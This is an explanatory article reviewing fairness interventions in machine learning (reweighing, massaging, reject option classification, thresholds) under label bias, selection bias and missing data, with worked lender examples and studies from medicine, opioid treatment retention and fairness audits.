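Massaging swaps equal numbers of labels between the groups, so the overall approval rate stays at the recorded 30%. It closes the gap mainly by rejecting repayers in group A. Reject option classification changes every decision within a certain distance of the threshold. If this affects equal shares of both groups, their approval rates meet halfway, at 37.5%, and many more people in group B gain approval than people in group A lose it. The perfect model ranks last when the models are scored against the records.

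Dropping the group attribute can have a similar effect to massaging. The model learns one pattern for everybody, mostly from group B's labels.

Selection bias distorts measured demographic parity as well as measured accuracy. Under malicious selection on the science course, reweighing improved both fairness and accuracy when measured on the original records. When measured on the biased records, accuracy appeared to fall and parity did not improve.

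### Limits of the student experiments

All the datasets concern students and come from only two sources. They differ in size, base rate and group shares at the same time, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. The near-equal base rates between groups matter most, because several of the best-rated methods push towards equal outcomes. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, reweighing trains the model as if the rates were the same. The researchers excluded the original Portuguese dataset from the mitigation tests because its pass rates differed by 6 points.

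Legast and colleagues deleted Open University records with missing values, so their results do not cover missing features. They also left out methods that act during training because, they argue, optimising accuracy and a fairness measure together can lead a model to choose the worst members of a minority when better ones are available. Adversarial debiasing, one such method, did well under label bias in experiments by Favier and colleagues, but *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* found that both it and a fairness penalty during training gave little or no improvement on face photographs.

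### When feature values are wrong

Recorded feature values can also be biased. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reprints a co-authored 2023 study that used synthetic data to examine this and other data faults. In one scenario, a college admits students partly on test scores that understate one group's skills.

If the scores are 50 points too low for that group, a model given each applicant's group can learn to add 50 points back. In the experiment, such errors slightly lowered the accuracy of ordinary training and added no unfairness. Dropping the group attribute prevented the correction, lowered accuracy further and created gaps on every fairness measure the researchers used. This weakens the case for dropping the attribute, despite the method's high ratings in the student experiments.

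In another scenario, loan clerks are more lenient with men who pay late, so the records understate how reliably women repay. Dropping the group attribute fully corrected the bias when decisions were checked against the true labels, as did setting separate thresholds to achieve demographic parity. Most methods that compare error rates failed because they calculate those rates from the recorded repayments. The thresholds worked because the errors shifted every woman's score by the same amount. They would have worked less well if the errors had also depended on other features.

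The study also simulated a real gap in repayment, such as one caused by past discrimination that left women with lower incomes. Enforcing demographic parity then lowered accuracy, and the loss grew with the gap. But as *ProbLog4Fairness* points out, the two kinds of label bias are equivalent in the study's mathematical model and differ only in which labels count as true. A lender therefore has to find out whether the gap in its records is real and, if it is, decide whether the model should reproduce it.

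### Causes and remedies in medicine

Medical researchers have more options because they can sometimes order a better test or recruit more patients. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) divide a model's error into three parts. Estimator bias is the average distance from the best possible prediction, variance is the change in predictions from one training sample to another, and irreducible error is what remains even with the best model. More records from a group can reduce estimator bias and variance, but not irreducible error. The table summarizes their advice.

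| Cause of the gap | How to diagnose it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or selection bias | Ask medical experts, compare the label with other measures of health, obtain better labels | Predict a different outcome, or use training methods that tolerate bias |
| Features relate differently to the outcome in each group | Balance the groups or train separate models, and compare results | Separate models or additional features |
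| Model too simple to fit all groups | Balance the groups, try a more flexible model | A more flexible model |
| Few records from one group and a very flexible model | Measure how much more data improves results in that group | More records, a simpler model or a penalty on complexity |
| Outcome harder to predict in one group | See whether performance stays low as data are added | Additional or different features, or a different task |

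Chest X-rays illustrate the last row. In a study that Petersen and colleagues cite, a model trained only on women still detected some lung conditions less well in women than in men. Breast tissue can obscure part of the image, so more X-rays of women may not close the gap, though an additional measurement might. In another study, further training on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced a skin-disease model's differences in performance between skin colours.

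Training on more records from one group can even improve results for the other. In one study of Alzheimer's disease, raising the share of women in a training set of fixed size slightly improved results for both women and men. This may be because the same pattern holds for both sexes but is clearer in women's scans.

The table is a guide based on theory and published cases, and Petersen and colleagues say its remedies come without guarantees. It puts label errors and selection bias in one row, but a team should separate them, because in the student experiments massaging helped with label bias and added unfairness under selection bias. Random label errors also need separate treatment from systematic ones, because a model with enough data can still learn the right pattern despite random errors.

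### Data with several faults

Real data can have missing values and wrong labels at the same time. A brief search found no study that tests fairness interventions on both faults side by side. Guha and colleagues' study of automated cleaning covers both, but it compares repairs such as imputation and relabelling rather than fairness interventions, and nobody knows which labels in its datasets are wrong.

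Many interventions need group labels in training, and *FairSplit* (2026) makes a related comparison between missing labels and wrong ones. On photographs of celebrities, a model without an intervention had a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. The paper's method reduced the gap to 21.8 points when 10% of the group labels were missing and to 28.0 points when 30% were missing. When 10% were wrong, the gap was 28.3 points, and when 30% were wrong, the method no longer helped. On these data, leaving a doubtful group label blank would have been better than guessing it.

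### Choosing a method

When the cause is unknown, Ceccon and colleagues suggest using their data bias profile to choose an intervention. A high label-bias score would point to methods that repair labels. But the score can also be high because base rates really differ, so it is more useful for deciding where to re-check labels than for choosing a method.

If some outcomes are unobservable, a team can test how much they matter. *The Fragility of Fairness* does this with Dutch census data, hiding the outcomes of everyone whose predicted probability was 0.3 or less. It then lets the hidden outcomes take any value and examines the effect on four classifiers, each satisfying a different fairness criterion. A lender that knows repayment outcomes only for approved applicants could run the same analysis.

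Some evidence goes against the advice not to delete records with missing features. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) found that deletion gave higher average fairness than filling in the most common value or copying values from similar records. As with the other cruder methods that appeared fairer, this result does not show that decisions improved.

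The table below combines these results with those on missing features and wrong labels. The evidence ratings are judgements. "Equal base rates" means that the true rates are equal, which a team has to support with information from outside the data.

| Fault | First step | Method to try | Method to avoid | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features missing for one group | Find out why values are missing, and collect them if possible | Missingness indicators, then a fairness intervention if a gap remains | Deleting incomplete records | Moderate: indicators help mainly when blanks are informative, and they can widen gaps |
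| Noisy labels, with random errors in both directions | Re-check a random sample from each group to estimate error rates | Ordinary training on more records, or group peer loss if a constraint is necessary | Equal opportunity or equalized odds on uncorrected labels | Strong that constraints can do harm; moderate for corrections, because most tests used artificial errors |
| One-sided label bias | Find out which group and which label the errors affect, and look for a better label | With equal base rates, reject option classification aimed at demographic parity; an equal opportunity constraint if the only errors are random missed positives | Equalized-odds post-processing | Moderate: proofs under strict assumptions, and tests on few datasets |
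| Absent records | Compare the data with outside counts of the population | Reweighing, with equal base rates | Massaging, or reject option classification aimed at demographic parity | Moderate for what to avoid; weak for reweighing, because experiments disagree |
| Cause unknown | Re-check labels, compare the data with outside counts, and report results under several assumptions | Reweighing as a trial if equal base rates are plausible, judged on re-checked labels | Any method chosen only for its accuracy on the recorded labels | Weak: reweighing helped under each bias in the mitigation tests on student records, but no study tests it as a default |

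## Checking which groups gain and which lose

A smaller gap does not by itself mean that anyone is better off, whichever method produced it. In the first lender example, group A had 60 repayers and group B had 40. Each intervention in the table cuts the gap between the two groups' true positive rates from 20 percentage points to 5.

| | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B | Gap | Change in repayers who get a loan |
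|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90% | 70% | 20 points | |
| Only B gains | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 6 more in B |
| B gains and A loses | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 2 more in B, 6 fewer in A |
| Only A loses | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 9 fewer in A |
| Both lose | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 4 fewer in B, 15 fewer in A |

The last two rows are levelling down, but anyone who saw only the gap would rate all four interventions the same. A team should therefore report the following, both for the new model and for a model trained without any intervention:

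- each group's true and false positive rates, with the number of people behind each rate;
- overall accuracy, on re-checked labels if there are any;
- how much these figures vary when the team repeats the training.

Repeated runs matter because chance affects the results, for example through which records end up in the training set. If group B's true positive rate rises from 70% to 73%, but runs of the same method routinely differ by 4 points, the team has little evidence that group B gained.

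### Whether levelling down can be justified

The case against levelling down is clearest in medical diagnosis, where diagnosing one patient correctly does not stop another from being diagnosed correctly. Suppose a model misses 10% of tumours in group A and 30% in group B. Making it miss 30% in both groups would equalise the error rates, but 20 more of every 100 group A patients with a tumour would go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B would be diagnosed sooner.

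The reply is that some benefits and burdens are limited. Suppose a clinic can offer extra support to 40 patients, and 100 patients in each group need it. A model that selects 30 of them from group A and 10 from group B fills every place. Changing the split to 20 and 20 lowers group A's true positive rate, but gives 10 places to people in group B who need them just as much. Someone who values equal shares for their own sake might even accept 19 and 19, although two fewer people in need would get support. The same reasoning applies to burdens such as a fixed number of fraud audits, where equal false positive rates spread the burden evenly among innocent people.

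This reply does not justify rejecting nine applicants in group A who would have repaid if the lender then lends the money to nobody else. The justification depends on whether anyone receives what the better-served group gives up.

### Who gained in a study of opioid treatment

In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model on 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes for opioid addiction. One task was to predict which patients would drop out, so that clinics could give them more support. Black patients dropped out in 60% of episodes and White patients in 53%, but the models exaggerated this difference. Among patients who did not drop out, the share wrongly flagged as likely to do so was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients. The models predicted poorly, with an AUC of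 0.66 to 0.69, so many scores probably lay near the threshold, where a small change in scores alters many decisions.

Reweighing and the reductions method brought the gap below 5 points, although the reductions method did not work with the neural network. Separate thresholds for each group also brought the gap below 5 points for three of the models, but left a 20-point gap with the neural network. The paper gives both the gap and the ratio between the two groups' rates, so readers can work out roughly what happened to each group.

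| Model | False positive rate, Black patients | False positive rate, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no intervention | 65% | 35% |
| Logistic regression, separate thresholds | 49–50% | 49–50% |
| Boosted decision trees, no intervention | 57% | 30% |
| Boosted decision trees, separate thresholds | 37–38% | 37–38% |
| Neural network, no intervention | 57% | 28% |
| Neural network, separate thresholds | 67% | 47% |

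With the first two models, Black patients received fewer wrong flags and White patients received more. With the neural network, both groups received more wrong flags, and the gap shrank only because the rate rose faster for White patients.

Whether a wrong flag harms a patient depends on what the clinic does in response. A reminder call is a minor inconvenience, while closer supervision of doses may be unwelcome. The unadjusted models also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did drop out, by 22 to 25 percentage points. If a flag leads to useful help, equalising the rates could take some of that help away. Patients who went to jail, died or were expelled by the clinic are labelled as not having dropped out, so some of the "wrong" flags may have gone to people who needed support.

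The results for age show why the comparison with no intervention matters. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the gap in false positive rates between younger and older patients widened with reweighing, from 5.3 to 7.5 points with boosted trees and from 4.4 to 7.4 points with the neural network, yet they describe reweighing as reducing this gap. The ratio between the lowest and highest rates across three age groups did improve.

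### Losing accuracy on complete, correctly labelled data

An intervention can lower accuracy even when no features are missing and every label is correct. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) generated 2,002 artificial brain scans, half with a deformation representing disease. They added a second, harmless deformation to 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. A neural network learned to treat this second deformation as a sign of disease. The table gives results for the case where it was next to the diseased region.

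| | Scans with the feature, no intervention | Scans with the feature, reweighing | Scans without it, no intervention | Scans without it, reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.2% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| True positive rate | 93.9% | 84.3% | 73.5% | 84.7% |
| False positive rate | 26.8% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 16.3% |

Reweighing almost eliminated both gaps, but overall accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.3%, and both groups lost more than 3 points. Within each group, some people gained and others lost. Among scans without the feature, the share of diseased scans that the model detected rose by 11 points, but it wrongly flagged twice as many healthy ones.

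Stanley and colleagues also made a version of the dataset with the same brains but without the misleading feature they had planted. Ordinary training reached 84.8% accuracy on it, so reweighing had removed about as much accuracy as the feature had added. At a hospital where the feature had no connection with disease, a model would lose no accuracy by ignoring it.

The results on the twin dataset also show that bias mitigation can do harm when there is no fault to correct. Unlearning, which trains the network until it can no longer identify the group, lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3%. Its true positive rate averaged 80% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a single run would have been weak evidence of how well the method works. Training a separate model for each group created a 23-point gap in true positive rates, because the groups' training sets contained different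 shares of diseased scans.

### Is mitigation a zero-sum game?

Earlier comparisons of mitigation methods concentrated on the trade-off between the gap between groups and overall performance. Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues (2023) compared 17 methods this way, and the results depended on the task, the model and the measure. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined which groups gained and which lost. They applied eight methods to 32 tasks based on tables of personal data, with 20 runs of each, and compared the results with those from no intervention.

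| | Rose significantly | No significant change | Fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, advantaged group | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged group | 55% | 40% | 4% |
| False positive rate, advantaged group | 7% | 48% | 46% |
| False positive rate, disadvantaged group | 61% | 36% | 3% |

The average gains and losses did not cancel out, although Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum. FairSMOTE, which adds artificial records to balance the training data, raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 8.1 points on average and lowered the advantaged group's by 3.5. Equalized-odds post-processing raised the disadvantaged group's rate by 2.5 points and lowered the advantaged group's by 4.3. Chen and colleagues also count a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because a positive prediction was the favourable outcome, but a false positive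 might harm the person who receives it, such as a borrower who is given a loan and then defaults.

Earlier studies of images and text had instead found levelling down, where the better-served groups lost and the others did not benefit. One proposed explanation is that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so they can satisfy a fairness rule on that data and still break it on new cases. In the study of tabular data, the models made errors on about 9% of their training cases, and the groups' gains and losses were similar on training and test data.

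MirrorFair combines a model trained on the real data with one trained on a copy in which everyone's group is switched. To try to avoid the losses, Chen and colleagues then applied it only to the disadvantaged group. Compared with applying it to everyone, this raised the advantaged group's true positive rate in 16 of 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The disadvantaged group's rate was the same in 31 tasks, and overall accuracy was the same in 28. The gap in positive predictions was larger in half of the tasks, as one would expect if nobody is made worse off.

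This required about one more positive decision per 100 people. A lender with 10,000 applicants would have to make about 100 more loans. A clinic with a fixed number of places could not add more, so it would have to take places from other people.

### Language models and the row for doing nothing

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional interventions with eight ways of prompting a large language model to make the same predictions. Each prompt described a person in words, usually after 16 examples that the researchers had chosen or altered to reduce bias. On average over six tasks, the conventional methods were 11% more accurate and their gaps were 48% to 60% smaller. The table shows some results for men and women in the Adult census data.

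| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, no intervention | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points |
| Reject option classification | 77.6% | 3.6 points | 15.7 points |
| Language model, no examples | 76.8% | 26.2 points | 17.9 points |
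| Language model, average of eight methods | 78.5% | 15.4 points | 10.3 points |

Adversarial debiasing nearly closed the gap in positive predictions but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. The language model's interventions improved on its baseline, but on average they were 6 points less accurate than an unmodified conventional model and had a slightly larger gap in true positive rates.

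The language model in the table was GPT-4o-mini. Four stronger models, including GPT-5, also did worse than the conventional methods on Adult, but newer models might do better. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies of language models had reported better results partly because their test sets had equal numbers from each group and with each label. When Li's team restored the natural mix of people, the average gaps grew by 36% to 138%. Their own study deleted records with missing values and reports gaps without each group's rates, so it doesn't show who gained and who lost.

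### When group membership is missing or guessed

A team can report results by group only if it knows each person's group. Some US lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses. This method works poorly for people who change their surname when they marry someone of another race, as Wang and Singh (2025) note in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*.

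Random errors in recorded group membership make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the groups are the same size, and a fifth of each group's members are recorded in the other group. The recorded approval rates are then 56% and 44%, so the gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20. The intervention may also reward or penalise the wrong people.

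Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, tested how well 14 classifiers cope with such errors. They changed the recorded sex of between 10% and 90% of people in four datasets and measured fairness by their true sex. Four classifiers did consistently well:

- reweighing;
- the reductions method;
- a method that allows for errors in the group labels;
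- adversarially reweighted learning, which uses no group labels and gives more weight to kinds of cases that the model often gets wrong.

Reject option classification was unfair on all four datasets at every level of error. Two other methods that allow for errors in the group labels were often inaccurate.

The test was easier than it sounds, because when 90% of people have the wrong sex recorded, the two groups have mostly swapped labels, and reweighing gives nearly the same weights as with 10% wrong. The hardest error rate is 50%, where recorded sex is random and reweighing gives almost every person a weight of 1. Any small gap at that level therefore cannot come from the weights. The fairness measure also averaged the differences in true and false positive rates, so a difference in one direction could cancel out a difference in the other.

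Wang and Singh compared six interventions while varying the accuracy of the group guesses from 0% to 100%. The disparate impact remover, which adjusts feature values until their distributions match across groups, was the least sensitive to wrong guesses. Ghosh and colleagues did not test it. When the guesses were reasonably accurate, the interventions gave more equal rates of positive predictions than the best ordinary model, with similar accuracy. Wang and Singh did not compare the groups' error rates, so their study provides little evidence about levelling down.

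Teams that guess people's group membership still need reliable group data. Ghosh and colleagues point out that even a method that works without group labels needs them for testing, and again after deployment, when the population may change. A team could ask a random sample of people for their group membership and use the answers only for evaluation.

### What an audit should compare its results with

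In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits on four prediction tasks from US census data. Each audit compared ordinary training with four interventions and used a fixed rule to recommend one. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training and the interventions, but kept them for measuring the results.

Separate thresholds designed for equalized odds reduced the gap between combined groups, such as Black women and White men, by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-off combined group. Part of this loss arose because the thresholds were chosen to optimize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy fell less, by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group, but this is still levelling down.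 Equalized odds can cause this by imposing a low ceiling on accuracy.

Other results looked less alarming once Tomar compared them with ordinary reruns. When the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, at least one measure for the combined groups got worse in 94% of cases. The same happened in 55% of cases between two runs of ordinary training that differed only in their random seed. Most of the threshold results had also lost too much accuracy for an auditor to recommend them. Among those with accuracy within 1 point of ordinary training, at least one measure got worse in 62% of cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from 55%.

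Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all the labels changed it in 54%. This does not prove that missing labels are harmless. Each rerun drew a different sample of people, while the comparisons with hidden labels kept the sample fixed, so part of the 54% comes from sampling. Tomar's audits also used the hidden labels to measure the results, which a real auditor could not do.

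When all the group labels were hidden, the recommendation changed in 60% of cases, but many of these changes were only in name. Without group labels, reweighing and one other intervention produce the same model as ordinary training, and the rule chose among the three alphabetically. Treating identical models as one option lowered the figure to 44%.

Tomar proposes that every audit report nine things:

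- **what it compared:** all the candidate methods, the rule for choosing one, and which candidates made identical predictions;
- **how to read the results:** how much they change between reruns, how many group labels were available, and whose were missing;
- **who bears the cost:** gaps between combined groups, the accuracy of the worst-off group, and how often the identity of that group changes.

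Most of this requires only one more run and calculations on data the auditor already has.

### Alternatives to constraining the model

If the report shows that a constraint mainly makes one group worse off, the team can try to remove the cause of the gap or leave some decisions to people. None of these studies measured what either option would cost, but an earlier example allows a rough comparison. In that example, groups A and B have 100 applicants each, half of each group would repay, and half of group B has no credit flag.

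| Option | Mistakes per 200 applicants | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce exact equalized odds | 60 | 0 points |
| No constraint | 40 | 20 points |
| A loan officer decides the 50 cases without a flag and is right 80% of the time | 25 | 5 points |
| Obtain the 50 missing flags | 20 | 0 points |

Obtaining the flags takes 50 requests and prevents 20 mistakes compared with no constraint. This is worthwhile if a request, including the trouble to the applicant, costs less than 40% as much as a mistake. Compared with equalized odds, the limit is 80%.

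The loan officer helps only if their decisions are better than the model's. An officer who was right half the time would add work without improving the lender's results. All of the referred applicants belong to group B, so that group would also wait longer for an answer. People can also be biased, like the participants who underrated boys in the experiment with student profiles.

Some labels are harder to correct than others. A clerk can check a loan against bank statements, but checking a medical label may require a biopsy. Sometimes the records already contain a better label, as with the patients whose chronic conditions were a better guide to need than their medical costs.

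The last option is not to deploy the model. This deserves serious thought in the opioid study, where the models often flagged the wrong patients and nobody tested whether flagging patients helped keep them in treatment. A clinic with enough staff could offer reminder calls to everyone instead. Otherwise, staff would have to choose whom to call, and their choices may be less accurate or less equal than the model's. The clinic would need to record those choices by group to find out.
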